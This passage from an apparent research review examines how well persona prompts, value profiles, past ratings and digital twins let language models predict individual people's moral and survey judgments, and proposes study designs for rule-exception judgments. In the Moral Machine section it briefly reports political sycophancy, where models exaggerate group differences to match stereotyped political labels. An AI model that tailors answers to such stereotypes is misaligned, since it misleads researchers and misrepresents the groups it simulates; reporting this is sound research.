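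The information is called "usable" because the measure counts only what this decoder can use, and a stronger model might get more out of the same text. The baseline is harder to beat than an ordinary no-persona baseline because the decoder trained without descriptions has learned how people tend to answer.

Four datasets were large enough for firm conclusions. They covered American opinion polls (OpinionQA), hate speech, the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) and moral judgments (ValuePrism). Past ratings significantly improved the predictions in all four. Value profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the usable information in those ratings. Demographics added little, usually not a statistically significant amount, except in OpinionQA, where political affiliation helped a lot. Combining demographics with a value profile generally worked best.

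Past ratings worked best partly because each person had given many of them. The hate speech dataset has about 43 ratings per person, and on average about half went into the description. DICES has about 400 per person. A researcher with only two or three past answers from each respondent shouldn't expect the same advantage.

ValuePrism is the only moral dataset of the four, but it has no demographics, so it can't show whether a value profile predicts moral judgments better than demographics do. Sorensen and colleagues also treated each value, right or duty in the dataset, rather than each person, as a separate rater. "Respect for property", for example, would have its own set of verdicts on different situations. It isn't surprising that a short text about values can predict those verdicts. A real person has many values, which conflict when a hungry child wants to skip a queue, and ValuePrism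 can't show how well a profile would predict that person's answer.

A value profile has other advantages over a list of past ratings. People can read it, and a respondent who disagrees with it could correct it. The decoder also seems to use the profiles sensibly. When asked whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, it gave "immoral" a 94% probability with a profile about the collective good, and "moral" a 92% probability with one about individual liberty. Another model correctly matched two profiles to the predictions they had produced 80 to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset.

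An inferred profile is a guess, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that different values may explain the same ratings. Someone who refuses every request to cut in line might care about equality, dislike disorder or distrust people's excuses. These reasons would lead to different verdicts on a stranger who wants to paint Hank's neighbour's mailbox.

Sorensen and colleagues also tried giving many people the same profile. Assigning each person whichever of two profiles best fitted their past ratings kept 60% of the usable information for DICES and 51% for OpinionQA. The two DICES profiles roughly described people who tolerate offensive language and people who react strongly to it. This difference resembles leniency, which suggests that much of the information a model gets from past ratings may be about how strict someone is in general. The Hate speech and ValuePrism datasets were harder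 to divide this way.

Similarly, *ExpertIVS* (2026) turned people's World Values Survey answers into narratives about their values, and found that demographics were largely redundant once a model had the narrative.

### Learning about groups or recognising individuals

Demographics might help more if a model were trained to use them. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people of the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment of short texts. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an arbitrary ID number for the person.

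When the test used new texts but people who had also appeared in training, demographics improved the predictions on all five tasks. The ID number, which contains no information about any group, improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. The improvement from demographics therefore may not mean that the model had learned how different groups judge texts.

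For people the model hadn't seen before, adding demographics was hardly better than using the text alone. This result is more informative because if the model had learned, say, that older women rate a certain kind of email as less polite, that should have helped it with new older women.

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using demographics to identify individual people. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, those four facts identify her as well as an ID number would. To check, they compared people with a unique combination of attributes to people with a common one. Predictions improved mostly for people with unique combinations, with no consistent gain for the others. The model had learned how particular individuals rate, and almost nothing about how demographics relate to ratings in general.

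The experiment mainly used one small model, all the raters were American, and the attributes didn't include politics, which is what made demographics useful in OpinionQA. But the name-tag problem could affect any study that trains a model on demographics and tests it on the same people. It is especially likely with small samples, like those in the classroom and pool surveys of MoralExceptQA, where nearly everyone would have a unique combination of attributes. Testing on respondents held out of training avoids the problem.

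### Five hundred answers per person

A digital twin is a model given a large record of one real person's answers and asked to reply as that person. If demographics fall short because they lack detail, digital twins should do much better. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, a "mega-study" of 19 smaller studies.

The participants had already answered over 500 questions, which took 145 minutes on average. More than half of the questions came from personality tests. The rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases, and willingness to pay for products. Peng and colleagues invited them back for new studies with new material, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or to apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 played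 each participant's twin and answered the same questions.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Individual-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close an answer is to the participant's, so random answers score well: even an answer one point off on a seven-point scale gets 0.83. The no-persona correlation is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers changed with the version.

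Giving the model the full record instead of the 14 demographic answers did not significantly change accuracy, but it raised the correlation by about a third, to a level that is still low. Correlation can improve without accuracy improving because it ignores errors that are the same for everyone. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics give ratings of 2 and 4. The model might predict 3 for both from demographics, and 3 and 5 from the full record. Every prediction is one point off, but only those from the full record show who gave the higher rating.

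The choice of model doesn't seem to explain the low correlation. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, as well as a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the earlier answers. The highest correlation they found was 0.232, from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. The record was also long enough, since a summary of about 13,000 characters worked about as well as the full 128,000.

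A more likely problem is that most of the 500 answers had little to do with the questions the twins had to answer. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, asked models to predict people's answers to personality questions. Models given only the earlier answers closely related to personality did nearly as well as models given the full record, while those given only demographics did much worse. But even directly relevant information doesn't guarantee success. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which also used personality questionnaires, reports that in many set-ups the predictions stayed close to typical answers, even when their average error was low.

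Exception judgments are hard to place among Peng and colleagues' outcomes. Correlations were higher for questions about conflict and helping others, but lower for political questions and those where one answer makes the respondent look good. A story about a hungry child at the back of a line involves helping someone, but one answer also makes the respondent look kinder.

### Why a German panel study found much higher correlations

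*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reached an individual-level correlation of 0.590, three times the mega-study's 0.197. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. Each prompt could include 38 demographic answers and up to 728 others, and the models predicted the answers to 183 more questions. The models were small open ones (Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3), so the higher correlation didn't come from a more powerful model.

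The most important difference is probably in the questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann set aside a random fifth of the non-demographic questions from a single year of the survey. For many of these, the prompt would have contained closely related questions. A model predicting someone's working hours, for example, might be given their job and pay. The twins in the mega-study had to predict answers in entirely new studies.

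The German questions are also mostly about the facts of people's lives. About two-thirds of the 183 cover work, housing, income and migration, and only seven (3.8%) concern attitudes, values or personality. Facts constrain each other in a way that opinions don't. A retired person rarely has a commute, for example, but may or may not think skipping a queue is acceptable. People probably also report facts more consistently, which would raise the maximum possible correlation.

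The demographics-only results support this explanation. Demographics alone gave correlations of 0.25 to 0.36 in the German study, compared with 0.145 in the mega-study. The German answers were therefore easier to predict even without the rest of the record, although having 38 demographic answers instead of 14 must have helped. The German sample also includes many migrants and refugees, and over a fifth of the questions concern migration and integration, which may have made the differences between people larger and easier to predict.

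The score of 0.590 is the best result from 60 set-ups, which combined the three models with five amounts of information, two formats for the record, and reasoning turned on or off. But picking the best set-up explains only part of the gap, because every set-up with the full record reached at least 0.446.

Kinzinger and Hartmann offer another explanation, that each answer in the German panel is more informative about a person than an answer to one of the mega-study's personality and cognitive questions. That may be true, but the two studies differ in both the records they use and the answers they predict, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. A better test would use both kinds of record to predict the same new answers.

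The comparisons within the German study are more useful for designing a prompt. Adding more of a respondent's answers helped, but on average the last quarter of them barely improved the correlation. Choosing the questions on which people differed most worked no better than choosing at random. More information helped most on the questions that were hardest for the model without a persona. For one version of Qwen 3, going from demographics to the full record raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third of questions and by 2.2 points on the easiest third.

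With the full record, every model was also more accurate when it read the original questions and answers than when it read a written summary. A summary can lose detail. For example, one woman chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take attention away from her. The summary said only that she doesn't get annoyed, which could also describe someone who chose the second-lowest option. But the summaries were about a third as long and hardly changed the correlations.

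### Reddit users judging conflicts

The best early evidence on moral judgments by real people comes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where users describe a conflict they were involved in and others say whether the poster was in the wrong. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, collected 210,000 of these verdicts from 13,000 people, along with other comments those people had written. Probably few of the posts describe someone clearly breaking a known rule, but the commenters are still judging what someone did in particular circumstances.

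The best model reached 86% accuracy when the test included conflicts it had seen in training. On new conflicts, all the models scored between 67% and 70%. About 71% of the verdicts were "not the asshole", so always giving that answer would have been slightly more accurate than any of the models. The models scored a little above that baseline on F1, which gives more weight to the rarer verdict.

Nearly all of the 86% accuracy on familiar conflicts must have come from the model having seen how other people judged the same conflict, not from personal information. The best model did just as well for people it had never seen (86.0%) as it did when they could appear in training (86.1%). A version that received only an ID number for each person still got 84.3% for new people, and an unfamiliar ID number carries no information about the person. Always predicting the majority judgment for each conflict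 might have done about as well, but the paper doesn't report that baseline.

Plepi and colleagues also found that scores rose with the closeness of the people in conflict. F1 was 59 to 62 for strangers and co-workers, and 65 to 68 for family. They conclude that personal information helps more with close relationships. The comparison doesn't include a model without personal information, though, so family conflicts may just be easier to predict. If their conclusion is right, personal information will help less with stories about queues, where the people involved are usually strangers.

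Later work on the same data shows that the choice of comments matters. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) tested their model only on new conflicts. Without any comments from the person, it reached 67.0% accuracy and an F1 of 56.0. Adding everything the person had written didn't help (65.9% and 55.9), and five random comments helped only a little (67.1% and 58.1). The five comments most similar to the new conflict raised the scores to 71.4% and 62.6, but always answering "not the asshole" is just as accurate.

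Henderson and colleagues also tried using only comments in which people revealed something about themselves. Comments that mentioned age, gender or some other identity gave the best F1 of these, 58.6, followed by statements of opinion at 57.4. Both scored well below the five most similar comments, most of which didn't fit any of the categories. A comment about a similar conflict can show how someone judges such cases even if it reveals nothing else about them.

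Predicting individuals has also helped in a related moral task. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that adding layers for individual annotators improved F1 by 10.2% in a model that identifies the moral values expressed in tweets. However, deciding whether a tweet expresses fairness or loyalty is quite different from deciding whether someone may break a rule.

### What to collect for exception judgments

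None of these studies tested individual predictions on exception judgments, so any advice about what to collect is an inference from other tasks. Each respondent's verdicts on similar cases are probably the most useful information. Past ratings predicted better than profiles or demographics in Sorensen and colleagues' comparison, and similar comments worked best on Reddit. Collecting verdicts also takes less time than a general survey. Participants spent 145 minutes on the mega-study's questions, enough time to judge more than a hundred short stories about broken rules at about a minute each.

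The choice of stories matters as much as their number. A single verdict can't distinguish a person's leniency from their sensitivity to a particular feature, so the examples in the prompt should include cases with and without each feature the researcher cares about. Five relevant examples might be enough to improve predictions, as they were on Reddit, but they are too few to measure a person's sensitivity.

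When there is no time for this, a short value profile is a reasonable substitute. It should probably be about rules and exceptions, because a person's general values or personality may have little bearing on a particular case. A researcher could ask respondents to describe a time they thought breaking a rule was fine and a time they thought it wasn't. If a model writes the profile from past verdicts, it should keep the details. "Usually strict about queues, but said 'maybe OK' when someone was in pain" is more useful than "values fairness".

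Demographics take little effort to add, so they are worth including as a comparison. Political leaning may help where a rule is politically contested, but demographics are less likely to help much with a story about a snack line. Whatever description the model gets, the test should use respondents who weren't in the training data and stories the model hasn't seen, and compare its predictions with the majority's verdict on each story. Otherwise a model could score well by recognising individuals, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment, or by learning what most people think of a familiar case, as on Reddit.

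## What persona prompts have done to moral verdicts

No published study appears to have scored persona predictions person by person on cases like those in MoralExceptQA. The closest studies are about whether to follow a local custom, who was in the wrong in a quarrel, or whom a self-driving car should spare. Most compare a model with a group or a whole population, so even a good score wouldn't show that a persona prompt can identify the few people who would turn the diabetic customer down. But they show how much personas change a model's verdicts, and some also show whether the changes bring those verdicts closer to the ones given by the people described.

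### When a preference conflicts with a local custom

The closest match is PACT, a set of stories from *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026). In each story, a custom of the country where it is set conflicts with a personal preference, and the model chooses between them. For example, a guest at an Indian dinner should wait for the host but wants to start while the food is hot. As in an exception judgment, there is a known rule and a reason to break it, but the reason is usually comfort, habit or taste rather than an emergency.

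Borah and colleagues tested five small open models released between 2023 and 2025 (from the DeepSeek, Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen families) and GPT-5.4-mini, the only 2026 model in any of the studies described here. The models' choices shifted by 7.8% when the country changed, by 1% when age changed and by 0.7% when gender changed. These details described the characters in the story, not a respondent whose answer the model was trying to predict.

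Whether the other person in the story minded mattered much more. Larger versions of the open models allowed the exception 1.9% of the time when only the person breaking the custom wanted it, 8.7% when only the other person did, and 26.2% when both did. Contractualism would predict that pattern. The strength of the reason made almost no difference. The main models allowed 23.5% of exceptions for weighty reasons such as health or privacy, and 24.4% for minor ones such as convenience. But Borah and colleagues sorted the reasons by keyword, and the weighty ones may have come up more often with strict customs, so this comparison doesn't cleanly test whether the models respond to need.

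To compare the models with people, Borah and colleagues showed 63 of the stories to 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant judged seven stories, saying what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. The country in the story and the participant's own country helped to predict the answers. The participant's age and gender did not, so a persona made of age and gender could have done little to help a model predict them.

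The models then answered the same questions, with and without a persona that gave the participants' country and demographics. At the group level, the test compared the share of simulated people who followed the custom with the share of real people who did. Personas did not consistently bring the two shares closer.

GPT-5.4-mini is an example of how hard such a result is to interpret. When asked what it would do, it chose the preference over the custom 13.6% of the time without a persona and 26.4% with one. The share among people was about 27% (calculated from the error figures in the paper), so the personas seem to have closed nearly all of the gap. The paper's table also shows the error falling, from 0.138 to 0.063, but its text lists GPT-5.4-mini among the models that personas made worse. Even if the table is right, only a test with shuffled personas could show whether the details mattered.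 When the model was asked what is appropriate, the personas changed almost nothing (9.7% without and 10.1% with, against about 25% for people).

Borah and colleagues also checked whether the personas disagreed about the same stories as people. For each story $j$, they calculated the level of agreement

$$u_j = \max(h_j,\ 1-h_j)$$

where $h_j$ is the share of people who would follow the custom. They did the same for the simulated people and correlated the two sets of values across stories. The best correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. This is a weak result on a lenient measure, because $u_j$ ignores which side the majority took. If 80% of people would follow a custom and 80% of the simulated people would break it, the story counts as a perfect match.

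The order of the options affected some models more than the personas did. In a separate check, OLMo 2 followed the custom 42% of the time when that option came first and 88% when it came second. Personas changed its overall share of exceptions from 64.8% to 64.9%. A study of exception judgments should therefore randomise whether "OK" or "Not OK" comes first.

### Predicting the choices of particular people

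*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) comes closest to testing individual predictions. Its dataset, UniMoral, contains moral dilemmas in six languages, some based on Reddit posts and others on classic psychological tests. The best-known dilemma from those tests is whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. That is an exception judgment, but many of the other dilemmas don't involve a clear rule.

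Participants chose between two actions in each dilemma, filled in questionnaires about their moral and cultural values, and wrote a short description of themselves. A model has to predict which action a particular person chose, with or without this information. Kumar and Jurgens conclude that moral context helped the three models they tested, all available by early 2025, but that moral reasoning still needs more specialised methods.

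The data would support a stricter test, because some participants judged 30 dilemmas each, enough to look for patterns in one person's choices. But only three people judged each dilemma, which makes the majority baseline unreliable. Two of the three might agree on a dilemma that would split a larger group evenly.

Researchers were predicting individual moral choices before language models could simulate respondents. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The study analyzed 10,000 of these people, each of whom had made 13 choices. Its statistical model gave each person their own moral weights, but assumed that these weights resembled those of others in the same group. This model predicted choices better than a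 version without individual weights.

Pooling people in this way would also suit exception judgments. Even when each person has judged only a few cases, data from thousands of others can show which combinations of leniency and sensitivity are common. A version that estimated each person's weights separately didn't improve as the number of respondents grew.

The design of *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) would transfer easily to broken rules. The paper uses data from 132 people, who each made 40 choices about which patient should receive a kidney. It gives a language model 20 of one person's choices and has it predict the other 20. It compares these predictions with those of the same model without the examples, and of two small conventional models trained on the same 20 choices. Replacing the kidney patients with stories about queues and property would provide the missing test on rule-breaking.

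### Matching the split in Reddit verdicts

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models reproduce the overall split in verdicts on the same Reddit forum as the studies described earlier, which tried to predict individual commenters. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 conflicts posted in the second half of 2024, with about 32 verdicts each. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every post to remove the forum's style, and the researchers kept only the 7.2% that the model never identified as coming from the forum.

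Most of the conflicts are ordinary quarrels between relatives, friends or partners, but some involve rules. In one, a 16-year-old cashier breaks a shop rule she hasn't heard of, and her sister, who is also her supervisor, writes her up without giving the warnings the shop's procedure requires.

Russo and colleagues asked each model for as many verdicts on a conflict as people had given. They then measured the gap between the two shares of "acceptable" verdicts:

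$$\Delta_i = \left|P_i^{\text{human}} - P_i^{\text{model}}\right|$$

The ten models date from 2024 and January 2025. Russo and colleagues also tried two kinds of persona. The first gave a random age and gender, drawn from what commenters had said about themselves. The second gave scores for age, gender and political leaning, inferred from the other forums where commenters were active.

| Method | Average gap |
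|---|---|
| Age and gender personas | 0.29 |
| Personas inferred from Reddit activity | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini without a persona | 0.25 |
| Predicting a 50/50 split every time | about 0.25 |
| o1 without a persona | 0.23 |
| A "council" pooling verdicts from several models | 0.22 |

Models given personas did slightly worse than the best models without them. The 50/50 row isn't in the paper, but it follows from how Russo and colleagues built the dataset. They spread the conflicts evenly from those that split people in half to those on which everyone agreed, so the average majority is about 75%, and predicting 50% whatever the conflict is wrong by about 25 points on average. Both kinds of persona did worse than that constant prediction by this measure.

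The persona results in the table used a setting that lets a model's answers vary randomly. With that randomness turned off, only the personas can make the simulated commenters disagree. The gap for age and gender personas was then 0.34, the same as for GPT-4o-mini with no persona, so varying age and gender evidently produced little of the disagreement found among real commenters.

The gaps were largest in the conflicts where people disagreed most. GPT models were off by about 34 points on these, while a 50/50 guess would have been off by only about five. Russo and colleagues noted in a 2025 preprint of the same work that the models often gave such a conflict the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

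### Sampling values instead of demographics

Russo and colleagues got much closer to the real split with their Dynamic Moral Profiling method, which gives the model a different set of values for each verdict. The values come from the reasons commenters gave for their verdicts, sorted into 60 types such as autonomy, honesty and loyalty.

The method starts with $G_0$, the share of all mentions that each value received across the dataset. People mention different values in different kinds of conflict, so each topic $t$ gets its own set of shares:

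$$G_t \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0)$$

A Dirichlet distribution produces sets of shares that add up to one. The number $\alpha$ controls how far a topic's shares can differ from the overall ones. For example, autonomy makes up 5.5% of all mentions. With $\alpha = 10$, its share in a topic would typically differ from that by about 7 percentage points, and with $\alpha = 50$ by about 3.

For a conflict with 32 human verdicts, the method draws 32 value profiles from the shares for the conflict's topic. One profile might give most weight to family, some to honesty and a little to fairness. For each profile, the model is prompted to judge the conflict entirely by those values. The model's 32 verdicts form the predicted split.

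This reduced the average gap from the council's 22 points to 8, which is the 64.3% improvement that Russo and colleagues report. That figure doesn't mean that the model got 64.3% of verdicts right or predicted any particular commenter better. These profiles describe imaginary commenters, unlike the value profiles inferred from a person's own ratings.

In the most divided conflicts, the gap fell from 31 points to 5, about what a 50/50 guess would achieve. But the method did more than make the verdicts more random. Across all conflicts its gap was 8 points, while a 50/50 guess would have had a gap near 25 because it does badly where people agree.

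The 64.3% is probably a little high. Russo and colleagues chose $\alpha = 10$, which gave the smallest gap. The gap was 13.7 points with $\alpha = 5$ and 11.6 with $\alpha = 20$. On 300 conflicts not used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, a 54.2% improvement. The council also had no information about the commenters' values, so part of the advantage comes from having human data at all. The detail in that data seems to matter, since profiles based on a standard psychological list of six broad moral concerns brought no improvement.

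A similar method for exception judgments could use the reasons people give for allowing or refusing a breach. It might predict how divided people would be about a new story about a queue, but to predict who would allow the breach, it would also need to link the values to identifiable respondents.

### Which personas blame more

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested richer personas on posts from the same Reddit forum. They chose 131 relationship conflicts that had divided people evenly, and created 500 personas by combining age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The models rated who was more to blame, from 1 (the poster) to 5 (the others). In a second part, personas that disagreed debated each other for up to five rounds.

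Ideology and personality affected the first verdicts most. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most and libertarian-left personas least. Older and male personas also blamed the author somewhat more, while social class made no significant difference. These patterns were similar for GPT-4o (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and Llama 4 Maverick (2025), but not for Qwen3-235B (2025).

In the three models that agreed, personas changed how much blame the author got but not which side got more blame. Every group of personas leaned towards blaming the author. GPT-4o without a persona did too, averaging 2.86, while people's verdicts on these conflicts averaged a neutral 3.

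Liu and colleagues note that psychologists have found similar differences between real liberals and conservatives, and between younger and older adults. But they didn't compare the personas' verdicts with those of matching groups of people on the same conflicts. A model could therefore get the direction of a political difference right but make it several times too large.

### Political personas in the Moral Machine

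Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, compared personas with matching groups of people. They used 14 personas in seven contrasting pairs, such as older and younger or conservative and progressive. The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B from 2023 and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each persona judged up to 10,000 accidents involving a self-driving car. The human results come from the original Moral Machine, where hundreds of thousands of participants had also answered questions about themselves.

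The accidents vary nine features, including the number of people, their age and their social status. For each feature, Kim and colleagues calculated the average difference in the probability of being spared. A value of 0.3 for age, for instance, means that young people's chance of being spared was 30 percentage points higher than old people's. The distance between two contrasting groups combines all nine:

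$$\text{MDD} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left(a_k^{(1)} - a_k^{(2)}\right)^2}$$

Here $a_k^{(1)}$ and $a_k^{(2)}$ are the two groups' values for feature $k$, and MDD stands for "moral decision distance".

GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart across nine features. That is equivalent to a gap of 48 percentage points if they differed on only one feature, or 16 points on each if they differed equally on all nine. Real conservatives and progressives gave nearly the same answers. Age and gender made the most difference among people.

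Much of the gap between GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas came from social status. The conservative persona favoured people of higher status, while the progressive persona favoured people of lower status. Real participants in every group leaned at least slightly towards sparing those of higher status. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model was following the political preferences it associated with each label, which they call a form of political sycophancy. The labels may also have implied stronger political views than the participants held, because many participants placed themselves near the middle of the political scale, while the prompt described only "a conservative person" or "a progressive person".

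Kim and colleagues used the same kind of distance to compare each persona with the real group it represented. The conservative persona was 0.90 from real conservatives, and the progressive persona was 1.16 from real progressives. Without a persona, GPT-4o was 0.85 from people overall. The two real groups hardly differed, so their politics gave the model little useful information, and the personas moved it further from both groups.

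Other personas did better. Six of the 14 put GPT-4o closer to the matching group than it had been to people overall, and 13 did so for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had started further away, at 1.02, and nearly every persona helped, so the improvement may be a general effect of having a persona. Llama 2's results are hard to use because it chose clearly in only 7% of accidents as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person.

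One of the nine features is whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Kim and colleagues show the results for this feature only in charts, without numerical values, so its contribution to the 0.48 is unclear. The feature also measures how much crossing illegally counts against a person whose life is at stake, not whether crossing illegally is ever acceptable, so it isn't quite an exception judgment.

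### Contracts and whistleblowing

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a study of contracts, found a more favourable result for personas. It compared eight models with ordinary people and lawyers who had judged whether someone consented to a contract, whether the contract was fair and whether a court would enforce it. On average, personas brought the models about 0.3 points closer to ordinary people on each question, and six of the eight models moved towards ordinary people and away from lawyers. The study compared models with a population, though, and simply telling a model that it is a consumer could make its answers less like a lawyer's.

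The whistleblowing study, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared models with two samples of people who read about a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet about it. The second sample rated duty as a motive 0.34 points lower than the first did on a six-point scale. Five models from 2024 and 2025 were given each sample's version of the story, along with a mix of ages, genders and student status that matched the sample. Their two sets of answers differed by at most 0.07 points.

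The two samples also differed in how researchers had recruited them, which the prompts couldn't convey, so the mismatch isn't purely a failure of the models. The models were more clearly at fault in judging motives. People thought the doctor who reported the fraud was no more motivated by helping others than the doctor who kept quiet, but all five models rated the whistleblower as more helpful, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. The models still ranked the doctor's choices much as people did. A persona could similarly produce the right verdict on a broken rule for reasons the respondent doesn't share, and then fail on a new case where the respondent's own reasons lead to a different verdict.

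### Which moral answers personas can change

Moral questionnaires are furthest from exception judgments, because they ask about general principles. They do suggest which parts of a judgment a persona is likely to affect. In 2024, Lee, Lee and Cho, in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave 200 random personas to seven models of that period, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They measured how concentrated the answers were:

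$$I = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 6}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are spread over the six options. The index is 0 if all six options are equally common and 1 if every persona gives the same answer. It was 0.46 for questions about harm and 0.50 for fairness, where about 90% of answers fell on two neighbouring options. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 for loyalty, authority and purity.

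Personas affected some answers much more than others. For example, the average score for valuing tradition was 2.48 for non-religious personas and 4.32 for Orthodox Christian ones. Lee and colleagues call the stability of answers on harm and fairness "inertia", and suspect that safety training contributes to it. But they had no human answers for comparison. Most people probably agree that hurting a defenceless animal is very wrong, so some of this stability may match human views.

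*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, on a similar questionnaire. It defined a model's moral susceptibility as the standard deviation of its average answers across 100 personas, averaged over the 30 questions. On the questionnaire's scale of 0 to 5, susceptibility ranged from 0.66 to 1.04, so the models changed their answers by roughly similar amounts.

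The models differed far more in how consistently they played the same persona. With randomness set low, Claude Sonnet 4.5's repeated answers varied by about 0.01 points and Grok 4's by about 0.3. Averaging several answers per respondent would therefore help more with Grok 4, though even its variation was small compared with the differences between personas. Costa and colleagues used invented characters, so these differences don't show whether a model would match real people.

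Judging an exception to a rule often involves both concerns that personas changed easily in 2024 models and concerns that they didn't. Respect for a summer camp's cannonball rule is partly a matter of authority, while a bee attack is a matter of harm. If current models still behave like those of 2024, a persona might change how strictly a model applies the rule but hardly affect how much allowance it makes for the bee attack. The simulated respondents would then differ in leniency but barely in how much a person's need to break the rule affects their judgment.

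## Checking for exaggerated differences between groups

A model given persona prompts can get the direction of a difference between groups right but greatly exaggerate its size. For example, if real conservatives are slightly stricter about queues than progressives, the model might make them much stricter. A simulation with this kind of exaggeration, called caricature, can still match the population's average answer and its overall amount of disagreement, so checks on those figures can miss it.

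### Splitting the variance

In the earlier invented example, two groups of equal size judge the same story, and 80% of one group and 60% of the other accept the exception. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of all the answers splits into a part between the groups and a part within them:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \sum_g w_g\,(p_g-\bar p)^2 + \sum_g w_g\,p_g(1-p_g)$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ that accepts, $w_g$ is the group's share of the population, and $\bar p$ is the overall share that accepts. The first sum is the variance between groups and the second is the variance within them.

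Overall, 70% accept, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each group is 10 points from the average, which puts only 0.1² = 0.01 between the groups. The remaining 0.20 is disagreement among members of the same group. Now suppose a simulation has 100% of the first group and 40% of the second accepting:

| | First group | Second group | Overall | Total variance | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
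| Real people | 80% | 60% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 (5%) |
| Simulation | 100% | 40% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 (43%) |

The simulation matches the overall share exactly and has the ideal spread ratio of 1. But it triples the gap between the groups, which makes the variance between them nine times too large, because that variance grows with the square of the gap. It also predicts that nobody in the first group will refuse, when a fifth of the real members do.

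This calculation requires simulated answers or the term $p_g(1-p_g)$; predicted probabilities alone are not enough. For example, a model might correctly predict 80% for everyone in the first group and 60% for everyone in the second. If a researcher treated those probabilities as answers, there would be no variance within either group, so 100% of the variance would lie between them. The model would then appear to greatly exaggerate the difference between the groups, even though its predictions were correct.

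### Political views and confidence in banks

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared these shares in people and models on two large surveys. It used ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model received a real respondent's demographics, which for Americans included political views. With one style of prompt, the model had to give the single answer that person would give, and with the other, the probability of each possible answer.

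Their stereotyping index is a simple difference:

$$\Delta\eta^2 = \eta^2_{\text{model}} - \eta^2_{\text{human}}$$

Eta squared ($\eta^2$) is the share of the variance that lies between groups. In the invented example, the index is 0.43 − 0.05 = 0.38.

Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' simulated answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the real variation and up to about 67% of the simulated variation. In each of seven political categories, between 13 and 24% of real people have a great deal of confidence in banks, so someone's politics is a weak predictor of their answer.

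These are the most extreme results, and the median index was only between 0.03 and 0.10 on the American survey and between 0.03 and 0.14 on the international one, excluding one combination of model and prompt that mostly produced unreadable answers. Chance may explain part of this smaller excess, though it can't explain a figure of 67%. With seven political categories and about 100 simulated respondents per question, politics would appear to explain roughly 6% of the variance even if the answers were unrelated to it. The human figures come from the full surveys, where this effect is negligible, and Chen and colleagues describe no correction for the difference.

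The larger model in each family had a higher index than the smaller one wherever both gave usable answers. Sonnet's gaps between groups were typically 2.3 times the real ones on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. Some of its differences were also false, not just too large. When Chen and colleagues checked which group was most likely to give answers at the high end of the scale, Sonnet picked the wrong group in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

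The models were no better at predicting individuals than a table of the most common answers among people with similar demographics. On the American survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model tied with it. On the international survey, the table was right about 39% of the time, and the models were right between 17 and 28% of the time. Two of the international questions are about breaking rules (claiming benefits without being entitled to them and avoiding a fare), but Chen and colleagues report no separate results for them.

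### Wider gaps or less disagreement within groups

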